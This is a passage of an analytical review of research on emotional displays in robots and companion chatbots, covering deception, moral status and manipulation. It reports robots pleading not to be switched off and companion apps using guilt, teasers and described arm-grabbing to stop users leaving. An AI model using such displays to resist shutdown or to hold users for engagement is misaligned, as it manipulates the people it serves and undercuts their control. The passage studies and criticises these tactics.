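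The students' negative mood fell from 19.4 to 15.3 on the questionnaire's scale after they met the robot, whichever version they saw. The researchers attribute the drop to the interaction with Pepper, but the study had no comparison group without the robot, so the students may just have relaxed once they knew what the experiment involved. Telling students one short story is also a weak test of a worry that is mostly about children, older people and long relationships.

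### Matching reactions to moral status

The deception argument concerns machines that feel nothing, but Schwitzgebel and Sebo's Emotional Alignment Design Policy also covers machines that might feel something. It requires designers to build machines that evoke emotional reactions suited to the machines' actual capacities and moral status. A machine that could feel pain would deserve sympathy when someone hurt it, unlike one that could not.

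Designers can break the policy by making an unfeeling machine seem to suffer, so that people care about it too much. Schwitzgebel and Sebo call this overshooting. It can lead people to form attachments that displace human relationships, and to give machines money and attention that people or animals need more. Kate Darling, who studies the ethics of robots, has suggested that people who learn to suppress their sympathy for lifelike machines might also become more callous towards humans and animals, though Schwitzgebel and Sebo treat this as unproven.

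The opposite error, undershooting, is to make a machine that has feelings seem to have none. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a company that creates an artificial person with human hopes and fears and houses it in a plain box with a text screen. The person longs to live, but when someone is about to delete it, the screen shows only a warning that ongoing tasks will be cancelled and a prompt to continue. Even a user who knew the box housed a person might find it easy to confirm the deletion. Schwitzgebel and Sebo compare this with the way people underrate the interests of farmed animals, especially crabs and shrimps, whose looks and behaviour are unlike ours.

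A design can also evoke the right amount of concern but the wrong kind. In another of their examples, a company makes a sentient assistant that hates working 168 hours a week and programs it to express satisfaction. This reverses the deception that worries Sparrow, because the display hides a real emotion.

The policy concerns the reactions that emotional displays cause, so it doesn't prohibit the displays themselves. A drone that flies sluggishly complies if its pilot thinks only of the battery, but if the same flight makes a child cry for the drone, the design overshoots for that child. Herdel's sad-faced drone made some viewers want to help it. The face would comply if they were playing along, but not if they thought the drone was unhappy. Designers would have to find out which was the case, and the recognition tests that most of them run can't distinguish the two.

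An expressive face may also fail to win sympathy for a machine that deserves it. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* cites an experiment in which people felt closer to a robot that responded emotionally than to a neutral one, but also research by Gray and Wegner that links apparent feeling in machines to people finding them creepy. Schwitzgebel and Sebo suggest combining familiar features, such as a face and voice, with strange ones, such as shifting shapes, so that people take the machine's interests seriously without assuming those interests are human. They accept that the mixture might repel people.

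The computer scientist Joanna Bryson helped write a set of British principles for robotics. One of them, which Sharkey and Sharkey quote, describes robots as "manufactured artefacts" and says designers should not exploit vulnerable users through deception and should make a robot's "machine nature" transparent. For today's robots this leads to much the same advice as Schwitzgebel and Sebo's policy, though a clear label might satisfy the British principle without changing how people feel about the robot. The advice would differ if a machine could suffer. The artificial person in the plain box satisfies the British principle because it is transparently a machine, but users may still delete it without hesitation.

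### When nobody knows whether a machine feels

It is hard to match people's reactions to a machine's moral status when experts disagree about that status. Schwitzgebel and Sebo recommend that the design reflect the disagreement. A chatbot could answer questions about its feelings by explaining why people are uncertain. Machines that are more likely to have feelings could have more features that evoke empathy, such as faces and voices. The aim is to make people unsure, not to convince them that the machine is half as important as a person. If a machine probably has goals of its own but probably can't feel, its design should suggest goals but not feelings.

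That last recommendation requires features that suggest one mental ability without the other, and eyes seem to suggest both. Dolan (2026), in *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind*, reports two experiments by the psychologists Hietanen, Linnunsalo and Küster. They used an image generator to make 48 realistic pictures of humanoid robots, showing each robot once with eyes and once without. Two hundred adults viewed 24 pictures each and rated, from one to nine, abilities such as self-control and the capacity to feel fear. Eyes raised ratings for agency, the ability to act independently, and for experience, the ability to feel. The increase was larger for robots with childlike proportions.

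The second experiment measured how quickly another 100 people sorted pictures of robots together with words. Some sorted words about agency, such as "planful" and "mindless", and others sorted words about experience, such as "emotional" and "unfeeling". They more readily linked words for having these abilities to robots that had eyes. The test measured associations, and a person can associate eyes with emotion without believing that a robot has any. The participants all came from Western countries and saw only still pictures. The researchers had digitally removed the eyes from human-like faces, so the difference may partly reflect how strange an eyeless face looks.

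Dolan gives no average ratings, so the result can't show whether people thought the robots felt much or almost nothing. It does make it hard to argue that eyes are only decoration. Linnunsalo takes the finding as a reason to study how eyes could improve interaction, because he thinks people need to perceive mental abilities in a robot to interact with it successfully. For Schwitzgebel and Sebo, the same finding would be a reason to leave childlike eyes off a robot that feels nothing.

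Schwitzgebel and Sebo would let designers tone down a machine's features to compensate when they know that people tend to overrate that kind of machine. They are more hesitant about designers making a machine seem less sentient than it may be to prevent dangerous sympathy for it. For example, a chatbot might be able to talk attached users into harming themselves. Hiding its possible feelings could protect those users, but it would arguably be another deception, and the policy leaves open whether that would be justified.

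In *AI systems must not confuse users*, Schwitzgebel proposes avoiding the problem through a "Design Policy of the Excluded Middle", under which developers would build only machines that clearly lack consciousness or clearly deserve moral consideration. Freire and colleagues treat this as a precautionary ideal and warn against assuming that developers could move directly from the first kind to the second. If the AI researchers they cite are right that machines with subjective experience are unlikely today but probable by 2100, developers will spend decades building machines whose status is unclear unless they stop making them more capable.

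Freire and colleagues also point out that designers can't match people's reactions to a machine's moral status unless they can assess that status with reasonable confidence. Until they can, the review advises them to avoid interfaces that encourage people to infer consciousness from human-like behaviour or from a machine's statements about itself. This is sound advice for a robot vacuum cleaner today, but it guards only against people caring too much. If a company still followed it after its machines had begun to feel, people would care too little about them, as with Schwitzgebel and Sebo's plain box.

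## How emotional displays can manipulate people

An owner can know that a companion robot's sadness is only a program and still cancel an evening out because of it. The robot's maker may have manipulated this owner without deceiving them. Telling people the truth about robots would not prevent this, so manipulation and deception are separate objections to emotional displays.

### From a display to an action

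An emotional display can influence someone who notices it and interprets it, perhaps as a sign of need, approval or threat. The interpretation evokes a feeling, such as pity, guilt or fear, and the person acts to relieve that feeling. For example, if a robot whimpers as its owner reaches for the off switch, the owner may hear distress, feel guilty and leave it on. The influence can fail at any step. An owner who mistakes the whimper for the noise of a worn bearing won't feel guilty, and one who feels guilty may switch the robot off anyway.

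A display deceives the owner if it leads them to believe that the robot is suffering. Manipulation happens later, when the owner's feeling leads to an action that the facts don't support. A pilot who lands a drooping drone out of worry is doing what its empty battery requires, and people who hurry out of a burning building because a robot looks frightened have good reason to leave. But the whimpering robot's condition gives its owner no reason to leave it on. One test for manipulation is whether the action would still make sense to someone who knew the machine's real condition and why its designer added the display.

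Recognising that an emotional display is manipulative may not stop someone from giving in to it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites research in which people who recognised a manipulative design still reported that it had influenced them.

Whoever designs an unpleasant display also decides what will end it. A car's seat-belt chime stops when the driver buckles up, which is worth doing anyway. A robot's maker could make the robot stop whimpering when a child stops kicking it, or when the owner renews a subscription. Giving in might be a sensible way to stop an unpleasant noise, even when the action it requires isn't otherwise worthwhile.

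### Switching off a robot that objects

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, each spend about ten minutes with the small humanoid robot NAO, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, NAO cried "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not "brighten up again".

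Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on. Only one of the other 42 did. People who heard the plea and still tried to switch NAO off hesitated for 10 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds for those who heard no plea. These averages leave out the people who never reached for the button, who were presumably the most reluctant.

Eight of the 14 people who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it, and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Their answers fit the idea that an emotional display arouses pity, which then leads people to act. But three said they simply had a free choice, and leaving the robot on had no downside for them. The plea also combined fear with a request. A robot that calmly asked to stay on while it saved its data might have persuaded as many people, so the experiment can't show how much the fear contributed.

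The hesitation times are harder to interpret. NAO had joked and talked about its birthday with half of the participants, and had kept politely to the task with the others. People hesitated longest when the businesslike NAO pleaded, for 14.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.2 seconds when the chatty one did. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the plea clashed with the impression people had already formed, in which case part of the delay was puzzlement. People liked the chatty robot more, and this greater liking was associated with more stress after the decision but not with longer hesitation.

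Some people resist such pleas better than others. In Horstmann's experiment, the plea did not change how long people hesitated if they had very negative attitudes to robots. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) summarises a similar result from a 2024 experiment by Őrsi and colleagues. People with positive attitudes were more likely to comply when a robot asked them not to turn it off, and people with negative attitudes were more likely to turn it off. Emotional displays may therefore most influence people who like robots enough to buy one.

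People will also give up time to spare a robot. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* describes an experiment by Marieke Wieringa in which people could shorten a boring task by shaking a robot. Most had no problem shaking a silent robot, but they chose the boring task when the robot made pitiful sounds. This is stronger evidence than Horstmann's that a display can work against someone's interests, because sparing the robot meant spending longer on the task. However, the article gives no numbers, and some participants may just have disliked the noise.

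Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz found that people were also willing to rethink a command when a robot objected to it aloud. *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014) compared a small humanoid with a robot that did not look human. Each robot protested aloud against a command that the participant was supposed to make it carry out. The humanoid shape did not significantly affect what people did or how much agency they attributed to the robot. These initial results could have missed a modest difference, but they give designers little reason to think that making a robot look less human will stop its protests from influencing people.

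Oberlender and Erel's own experiment shows that a machine can affect people's feelings without pleading. Forty students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm leaned over as if interested, and then they switched the arm off. In one group, all the arm's motors cut out at once, as they usually do, and most students described the arm as though it had "died". In the other group, the arm slowly folded in on itself first, and most said it "went to sleep".

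In an experiment with students, a robot arm's folding movement served as an emotional display that made them feel better about switching the arm off and made it more likeable. The experiment didn't measure whether the students would have refused to press the button, but a company that wanted its robots to stay on could make the shutdown look as much like a death as possible.

### Emotional appeals in a guessing game

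Saunderson and Nejat (2019) compared ten ways for a robot to persuade someone in *It Would Make Me Happy if You Used My Guess*. Two hundred people estimated how many jelly beans were in a jar after two competing robots each suggested a number. According to the University of Toronto's engineering news site, the emotional robot clutched its hands to its chest and said using its guess would make it happy. A logical robot pointed at the jar and said its computer vision system could detect a certain number of beans. Other robots pleaded politely or told people they would be idiots not to listen.

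In a test of ten persuasion strategies with 200 people, the emotional and logical approaches showed the most potential. The emotional one was slightly ahead, but a lead that small could easily be due to chance. In *Investigating Strategies for Robot Persuasion in Social Human–Robot Interaction*, Saunderson and Nejat (2022) therefore ran a simpler comparison in which one robot used either emotion or logic and the other stayed neutral. The emotional appeal had significantly more influence than both the logical appeal and the neutral robot.

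The appeal is an unusually clear case of emotion taking the place of a reason, because a robot's happiness has no bearing on the number of beans in a jar. However, the stakes were trivial, and some people may have changed their guesses to play along with a charming robot. They might behave differently if the robot were advising them on something important, such as a pension.

Technical education didn't protect people from this influence. In the 2022 study, participants from business, engineering and the physical sciences followed the robots more closely than those from the life sciences and humanities. Engineers may have trusted a robot's ability to count more than others did. The result also combines emotional and logical appeals, so it doesn't show that engineers are more sentimental.

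Other recent experiments suggest that seeming to have feelings is not enough to make a robot persuasive. In *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (2025), a NAO robot interviewed people about their study habits, either matching its expressions to their emotions or staying neutral. People thought the emotional version had more of a mind and was more empathic, but this had little effect on how persuasive it was. Its expressions showed that it was responding to the person, whereas the jelly-bean robot told people what would please it. An emotional display may need to indicate a particular action to manipulate people into taking it.

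A robot can also persuade people without displaying much emotion. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) reports that people followed a robot's suggestions for reallocating resources in 22 of 36 attempts. They complied in nine of 12 attempts when the robot wore clothes and had knowledge about itself, and in six of 12 when it had neither. These numbers are too small to show that either feature mattered.

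Saunderson has since helped reassess the jelly-bean robot in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026), which grades machines by what they claim about themselves. A Level 0 machine claims no human qualities. A Level 1 machine may look or sound human but reminds people that it is a machine. A Level 2 machine implies that it has its own aims, and a Level 3 machine claims to have feelings or a lasting self. The paper places the appeal to the robot's happiness close to Level 3.

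Their scale measures deception and is a poor guide to manipulation. They would also put a vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" at Level 3, although it pressures nobody. A cleaning robot in another study asked people to step aside because it was "just a poor cleaner who has to do its job". This request is only Level 2, but it uses pity to get people to move.

### Guilt at goodbye

The most detailed evidence on commercial products concerns chatbots. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. People often say goodbye to these apps as they would to a person. Across three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23% contained a goodbye, and more than half of the longest conversations did. A goodbye shows that the user is about to leave and gives the app time to respond.

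The researchers used a language model to play the user in six popular apps. The model said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers classified the app's reply, collecting 200 replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common kind suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

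Role-play may explain some of these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random, and a possessive character might grab a user's arm because people enjoy the drama. That explanation is less plausible for Replika, which markets a single caring companion and gave manipulative replies to 31% of goodbyes.

To test whether the tactics worked, the team had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot built for the study, and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies and could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

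| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

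Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. De Freitas and colleagues report that the tactics increased engagement by up to 14 times, but that increase was from almost no messages to about four. People stayed at most about a minute and a half longer.

Of the five replies, the neediest kept people in the chat for the shortest time. In it, Jessie said that it existed solely for the user and begged them not to leave. The most effective reply displayed almost no emotion. It said only that Jessie wanted to say one more thing, and everyone who answered it showed curiosity. A rule against chatbots claiming to have feelings would therefore not cover the most effective reply, though it would cover the begging.

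Only curiosity and anger helped to explain the extra conversation; guilt and enjoyment, which the team also asked participants about, did not. Some people wrote back to complain, for example by asking "Are you threatening me?", and each complaint counted as engagement. Of those who answered the begging message, 54% replied politely, and one person reassured Jessie that it had been "more than enough". Like the students in the early experiments on politeness to computers, these people followed a social rule towards a machine, but here doing so kept them in a conversation they were trying to end.

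Sad displays therefore did not simply keep people talking by making them feel guilty, at least when they had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. De Freitas and colleagues expected this, because guilt usually depends on an established relationship. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, which didn't test begging, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. Someone who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year may well feel guilty about leaving it, and experiments with 15-minute conversations can't rule that out.

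### What a body might add

A robot could stand in the doorway to stop someone leaving, whereas Jessie could only describe grabbing someone's arm. A robot also stays in the room after the conversation ends, so its owner can't get rid of a sad face by closing an app. Berzuk and colleagues cite evidence that people comply more with requests from physical robots than from characters on a screen. They also point out that a robot's mechanical limits can put pressure on people, such as when it can hand a customer a product but can't take it back.

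People can feel uncomfortable face to face with a robot even when nobody designed it to manipulate them. In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a study of a robot that made small talk during a shared task, some participants felt an "obligation" to respond. Hamacher and colleagues' omelette-making robot asked each person whether it had performed well and got the job, which made several people visibly uncomfortable. One said he felt bad about refusing it and that its face had looked sad, although it was not programmed to react to rejection.

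Five of Hamacher's participants also said that being unable to qualify their answer made the question worse. A person who can only answer yes or no has to choose between approving of bad work and apparently hurting the robot. Letting people say "No, but you were good company" would relieve some of the pressure without changing the robot's face.

These findings make it likely that a needy goodbye would be harder to ignore from a robot than from an app, but they don't establish it, because none of the experiments tested the same farewell in both forms. Researchers could test this by putting a companion robot by the front door in some homes and the same character on a tablet in others, then recording how often people delayed going out. The evidence comes from chatbots, small humanoids and robot arms, so it applies even less directly to drones and farm machines.

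### Who profits from the feeling

Companion apps earn money from advertisements, subscriptions and in-app purchases, all of which grow when people use the app for longer. The hint that Jessie had one more thing to say added 82 seconds to the average conversation. If users of an app said goodbye a million times a day and the effect lasted, the company would gain about 22,700 hours of use every day. Users would gain little, since people who received the hint didn't expect to enjoy continuing the conversation any more than people who received a neutral farewell did.

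People who read the begging or grabbing messages were much more likely to say they would stop using the app and warn others about it. The hint did not have this effect, even though people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. Competition may therefore drive out clumsy emotional pressure but leave the more effective kind.

Flourish suggests that a company can do without these tactics. It is a public benefit corporation, meaning a company with a stated social purpose, and it had no advertisements or paid extras at the time of the study. But one app isn't enough to show that the business model made the difference. Chai had a far lower rate of manipulative replies than Replika, even though Chai showed advertisements and Replika didn't.

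De Freitas and colleagues also leave open whether the companies intended the manipulation. A model could learn needy farewells from human writing. If a company then kept whichever replies produced the longest conversations, it could end up with manipulative ones that nobody had asked for. The company would still be responsible once it knew, and it could find out by counting the messages sent after a goodbye.

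A robot's maker can use emotional displays to keep earning money after the sale. Wieringa imagines a new Tamagotchi, the virtual pet that many people once looked after devotedly, whose owners have to pay to feed it. The company could make the pet act hungrier whenever sales fell. Berzuk and colleagues cite evidence that one-sided attachments to media figures and artificial characters increase people's intention to buy things and encourage impulse purchases.

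Robots can use emotional displays to obtain personal information, which can be as valuable as money. Berzuk and colleagues describe a robot that persuaded people to reveal intimate details by first confiding its own "secrets", and another, MIT's Boxie, that obtained personal information because people found it adorable and unthreatening. A person who confides in a friend usually learns something about the friend in return and can expect some discretion. The robot's secret is scripted, and the owner's answer may go to a company's server. Trading secrets in this way exploits a sense of fairness rather than pity, so an owner wary of sad faces could easily miss the manipulation.

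### When the influence serves the user

Saunderson defends persuasive robots with the example of a patient who refuses to take medicine. He argues that if the robot can only say "Take your pills" and the patient says no, the conversation ends and someone has to call a nurse. Babel and colleagues go further and suggest that a robot might be justified in telling a chemotherapy patient that it will be "very upset" if they skip their medication. In *Eliciting cooperative persuasive dialogue by multimodal emotional robot*, Yoshino (2021) proposes a robot that gets angry when its user keeps putting off exercise.

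The defence depends partly on whose goal the display serves. A display that gets a patient to take an effective drug benefits the patient, while one that keeps a user in an app for one more message mainly benefits the app's maker. Sometimes both sides benefit, as when a fitness company earns more from a customer who exercises. But their interests can conflict, for example when the customer is injured and ought to rest. A robot that serves the customer would then stop looking disappointed about missed workouts, even if the company lost money.

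Serving someone's interests is still not enough, because the person may reject the method. A man who wants to run three times a week may welcome a cheerful reminder but hate a robot that makes a sad face to make him feel guilty. Another may ask for the sad face because he knows he ignores polite reminders. If he chose it himself and can switch it off, he is using the robot to manage his own behaviour. The same face would be much harder to defend on a robot that his health insurer installed.

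Babel and colleagues propose that the machine and the user agree in advance on the goals, the methods the machine may use and the risks, using concrete scenarios instead of a long contract. The agreement should cover methods because a user who agrees to take medicine hasn't necessarily agreed to emotional pressure. It should come before the user grows attached to the robot, because someone who is afraid of upsetting it may also be afraid to refuse. Young children and some older people can't consent to this, so their guardians would have to decide for them.

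Even with consent, Saunderson's example leaves out the option of finding out why the patient refuses her pills. They may make her dizzy, for example. A nurse would ask, and might then call the doctor about the dose. A robot that looks hurt until she swallows the pills would record a success and leave the dizziness unreported. It should first ask why she is refusing, explain what the medicine does and tell a person if she still says no. Emotional pressure is easier to justify when someone wants to act but keeps putting it off than when they have decided against it.

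In *Robotic Nudges*, Borenstein and Arkin consider the more ambitious goal of designing robots that steer people towards being more socially just. The main beneficiaries could be other people, so the user's own welfare can't justify the influence. Many users might approve of becoming fairer but object to a manufacturer deciding what fairness requires.

The defence also assumes that emotional pressure works. Yoshino's slides present the angry exercise coach as a hypothesis to test. In *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions*, Roth, Reig and colleagues had people play a competitive game against a humanoid that either encouraged or discouraged them. According to Donders Wonders, a science blog, everyone improved over the 35 rounds, but people who heard remarks such as "you are a terrible player" improved less. In another experiment, Saunderson and Nejat found that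 a robot was more persuasive when it offered rewards than when it imposed penalties, and that people resisted robots in positions of authority. An opponent's taunts differ from a coach's anger, but the maker of an angry coach should have to show that it gets people running more often than a friendly one.

A company that believes its users would endorse emotional pressure from a robot could sell the robot with that feature switched off. The number of people who turned it on and kept it on after the first few weeks would be better evidence of endorsement than the number who gave in to the pressure.

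## Emotional displays in homes

The buyer of a home robot may be able to switch off emotional displays that put pressure on people, but the buyer's partner, children, carers and guests may have no say. People who live with the robot may also see its sad face every day, including when they are ill, tired or grieving.

Homes are also private places, where people undress, argue and talk about money. A robot with a fixed smile doesn't need to record any of this, but one that adapts its expression to people's moods has to watch their faces or listen to their voices. A more responsive display usually requires more information about everyone in the house.

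### Companion robots and chore robots

The emotional display is much of what a companion robot offers. Qoobo, for example, would be an ordinary soft cushion without its swinging tail. A robot vacuum cleaner can clean the floor without playing a cheerful tune. Its display is there to communicate, and is worth having if it gets the owner to empty the bin or free a jammed brush. An icon of a full bin would often prompt the owner more effectively than a sad face.

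A chore robot's display can also be dangerous if it suggests abilities the robot lacks. Van Maris (2021), in *Ethical Implications of Artificial Expression of Emotion by Social Robots*, warns that someone might fall over a robot because its behaviour led them to think it was aware of its surroundings. Eyes on a vacuum cleaner could give this impression if they seemed to look at a person the robot had not detected. A resident carrying laundry downstairs might then expect the robot to move out of the way.

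Most of the research on emotional displays in homes concerns toys and companions, so it bears on chore robots only indirectly.

### How families made sense of Cozmo

Cozmo is a palm-sized toy robot with animated eyes and small forklift arms. It beeps and moves but doesn't recognise speech. Six Swedish families, each with at least one member aged 8 to 14, kept one for a week or two and filmed themselves with it. In *Are You Sad, Cozmo?*, Pelikan, Broth and Keevallik (2020) analysed such videos turn by turn to see how people responded to one happy animation and one sad one.

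When Cozmo looked happy, people usually carried on with what they were doing. When it looked sad, they often reconsidered what they had just done, so the researchers compare sadness to a "rewind button". People also read more into the animations than the designers had intended, which gave them more ways to keep playing. The researchers therefore think vagueness can be useful to designers. That makes sense for a toy, but the owner of a jammed vacuum cleaner needs to know which part to clean.

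People can reconsider a move without believing that Cozmo is unhappy, just as a quiz player thinks again after hearing a buzzer. The method records people's actions but not their beliefs. A two-week stay also can't show whether a sad animation would still make people reconsider after a year.

*When a Robot Comes to Life* (2022), by the same team, closely examines one minute of video. A teenager called Oskar was on the sofa with his sister Selma and her boyfriend Niklas, who was meeting Cozmo for the first time. When Cozmo rolled towards Niklas and said his name, he looked at it and answered "yeah, hello". At another point, the group inspected the robot as an object. Cozmo's sound designer told the researchers that people needed to understand "that it is a living thing", but this family switched easily between treating it as alive and as a piece of plastic.

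Cozmo could greet Niklas by name only because it had scanned his face and someone had typed his name into the app on Oskar's phone. Niklas seems to have gone along with this happily. A guest who did not want a toy to scan their face would have to say so in front of their hosts, and some would find that harder than refusing permission on a website.

### Children and a disappointed robot

A robot's sadness also made children change their minds in an experiment at a Paris school. Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Expressive Robots*, asked 22 children aged 6 to 11 to design a necklace with QTRobot, a 63-centimetre humanoid with a screen for a face. The child chose a bead and showed it to the robot, which responded without words under an experimenter's control. To show happiness, it smiled, raised its arms or did both. To show sadness, it frowned, lowered its head and arms,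 or did both. The child could then keep the bead or choose another. Each child made 12 choices, so the table gives results out of 44 for each of the six displays.

| Robot's display | Kept the bead after a happy display | Changed the bead after a sad display |
|---|---|---|
| Face only | 40 | 41 |
| Body only | 39 | 42 |
| Face and body | 38 | 41 |

Children followed the robot's apparent wishes in 241 of 264 choices (91%). Using the face and body together made no significant difference, so a designer could influence children with just a frown.

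Zibetti and colleagues compared the children's choices with chance, which overstates the effect in the happy trials. Most children would presumably keep a bead they had just chosen even if the robot did nothing. The sad trials are better evidence, because children changed their choice 94% of the time. But the robot's reaction was the only feedback in the game, and some children may have taken a frown to mean "wrong answer", without feeling sorry for the robot. The researchers did not interview the children, and they acknowledge that obedience or a wish to please could explain the results as well as empathy.

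Children gave up nothing by changing a bead, and a frown might have much less effect on a child who had to give up a favourite toy. The experiment was also limited to a single short game with a new robot. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about robots that react to children's choices at home. A robot that looked disappointed when a child chose a book instead of a paid game could influence the child without saying anything a parent would notice.

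Children also notice when a robot's emotion doesn't fit. In *My Unconditional Homework Buddy* (2023), ten children wrote 74 comments for a homework robot and could attach an emotion to each, but they left 27 neutral. When the robot's expression did not match its words, children thought it was bored or uninterested, and some said the same emotion might become repetitive. A homework robot that showed delight at every correct sum could therefore seem uninterested.

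### Four weeks with Pepper

In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) studied attachment over time through repeated meetings between the humanoid robot Pepper and people living independently in two retirement villages. They recruited 17 people and analysed results from 14, aged 61 to 90.

Each person met Pepper twice a week for four weeks. Sessions lasted five to eight minutes, during which the robot talked about the wonders of the ancient and modern worlds and asked simple questions. Ten people had four sessions with an emotional Pepper and four with an unemotional one, and the order varied between people. The remaining four met only the unemotional version. The emotional Pepper raised its chin, spoke faster and at a higher pitch, and made larger arm movements when it was happy, and did the reverse when it was sad.

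Attachment was mostly low to medium and did not change significantly over the four weeks. The ten people who met both versions were no more attached to Pepper after the emotional sessions than after the unemotional ones. But two of the 14 participants (14%) were highly attached by the end of the fourth session and stayed that way. They matter more to the ethical worry than the average does, because a robot could be harmless for most owners and still harm a few. With such a small sample, the true share of highly attached people could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 43%.

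The two highly attached participants had both met the emotional Pepper, but this is weak evidence that its emotions caused their attachment, because ten of the 14 participants had met it. If attachment had nothing to do with emotion, the chance that both would come from those ten is (10 × 9) / (14 × 13), or 49%.

The ten also agreed more strongly than the other four with the statement "I have feelings for Pepper", and saw the robot more as a social being. Both differences were only just statistically significant, and the team made many comparisons, so either could be due to chance. With groups of ten and four, the study could reliably detect only very large effects, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

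At the end, the researchers asked the 14 participants whether Pepper had been emotionally deceptive, defining this as a display of emotion that may give users a wrong idea of the robot's abilities. Three said it had, and all three found this acceptable because Pepper would otherwise have seemed too much like a machine. Most of the others thought of it as a machine or tool anyway. Under this definition, however, someone could understand Pepper's abilities, answer "no", and still believe that it was fond of them.

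The study is somewhat reassuring about short lessons from a robot but much less so about living with one, because the eight sessions totalled about an hour at most and took place in an experiment room. Thirteen participants had partners and said they were not lonely. Van Maris and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people with mild cognitive impairment responded more strongly to a robot on nearly every measure, though the robot and its tasks were different.

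### Faces and voices that people like

Companies that make companion robots have a commercial reason to find out which emotional displays people like. Shaun Macdonald and Josh Yip of the University of Glasgow gave 24 volunteers augmented-reality headsets that added virtual faces and voices to a real Qoobo companion robot. Robohub's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026), the university's account of the work, lists five faces (animal, robot, emoji, anime and eyes alone) and five kinds of sound (cat noises, human-like sounds, electronic noises, music and "animalese", the nonsense speech in the *Animal Crossing* video games). The volunteers ranked combinations by how clearly they expressed emotion, how much empathy they evoked and how appropriate they seemed.

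People liked animal faces and sounds, which suited Qoobo's character as a furry pet, but they ranked anime faces just as highly. Yip suggests that anime faces can express more than a real animal's face without seeming uncanny. Faces conveyed emotion better than sounds did. Human-like sounds were easier to interpret than animal sounds, but people liked them less.

The volunteers said it was very important to be able to read the robot's emotions, but this had little influence on which designs they preferred. *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots* reports a similar result for Reachy Mini, the small robot with antennae, whose expressions affected how warm and sociable it seemed even to people who misidentified the emotion. A companion robot can apparently be appealing without being clear, so a vacuum cleaner maker that chose sounds by popularity might choose ones that owners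 enjoyed but could not understand.

Pet owners were more likely than others to treat the animal-like designs as real pets and the robot-like designs as machines, so two people in the same home may respond differently to the same face. The Glasgow study measured first impressions, and a family could tire of the voice they liked most in a short session after hearing it for a month.

### Companion humanoids in 2026

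The emotional displays of robots on sale are becoming much more lifelike. On 30 June 2026, the Chinese company UBTech launched the U1, a life-sized humanoid with realistic skin. China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) lists two household versions: the cheapest, which has only part of a body, at 119,800 yuan (about $17,600), and one with a full body at 169,800 yuan. A third version, mainly for businesses, costs up to 990,000 yuan. UBTech had taken more than 13,000 pre-orders by early July, over ten times the number of full-sized humanoids it sold in 2025.

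UBTech says the U1 can recognise more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy. That figure depends heavily on the test, because emotions acted out for a camera are easier to recognise than those people show in everyday life. The robot has cameras in its eyes, sensors in its chest and microphones, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese Company Rolls Out Hyper-Realistic Humanoid Robots for Companionship* (2026). An owner who wants it to notice their mood has to accept that it watches and listens, and so do their visitors.

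UBTech restricts the U1 to adults and describes its robots as emotional companions, "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". That label may do little to limit what owners expect. Digital Journal's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) quotes a description of the robot as one that "will love you unconditionally". The company's founder, Zhou Jian, also argued that the price was reasonable for a good-looking robot that did chores and provided companionship. A hurt expression on a robot that does both could be ambiguous, because it could signal a problem with a chore, such as a laundry basket that is too heavy, or a reaction to the owner's absence.

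Another Chinese company, Yanxi Technology, has built a robot that can cry, the Yansyn-X2. *Túlléptünk egy újabb határt*, a Hungarian report from PCWPlus, describes how someone at a conference in Shanghai asked the robot whether it could cry. A few seconds later, it made a sad face and shed a single tear. A program analyses the tone and content of the conversation, motors move the silicone face to match, and tiny channels then release a drop of liquid at the corner of the eye. The robot can gesture, turn its head and follow people with its gaze, but it can't walk.

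Vătu (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are getting even creepier (this one can cry on command)* that the robot can cry during an emotional conversation as well as on request. Everyone at the demonstration knew that the requested tear was a trick, but to someone describing a bereavement, a tear would suggest that the robot shared their grief. This is harder to excuse as good manners than a spoken "I'm sorry", because tears are difficult to fake and people therefore often take them as a sign of real feeling. The bereaved person could also end up comforting the robot, much as Herdel's sad-faced drone made some viewers want to help it.

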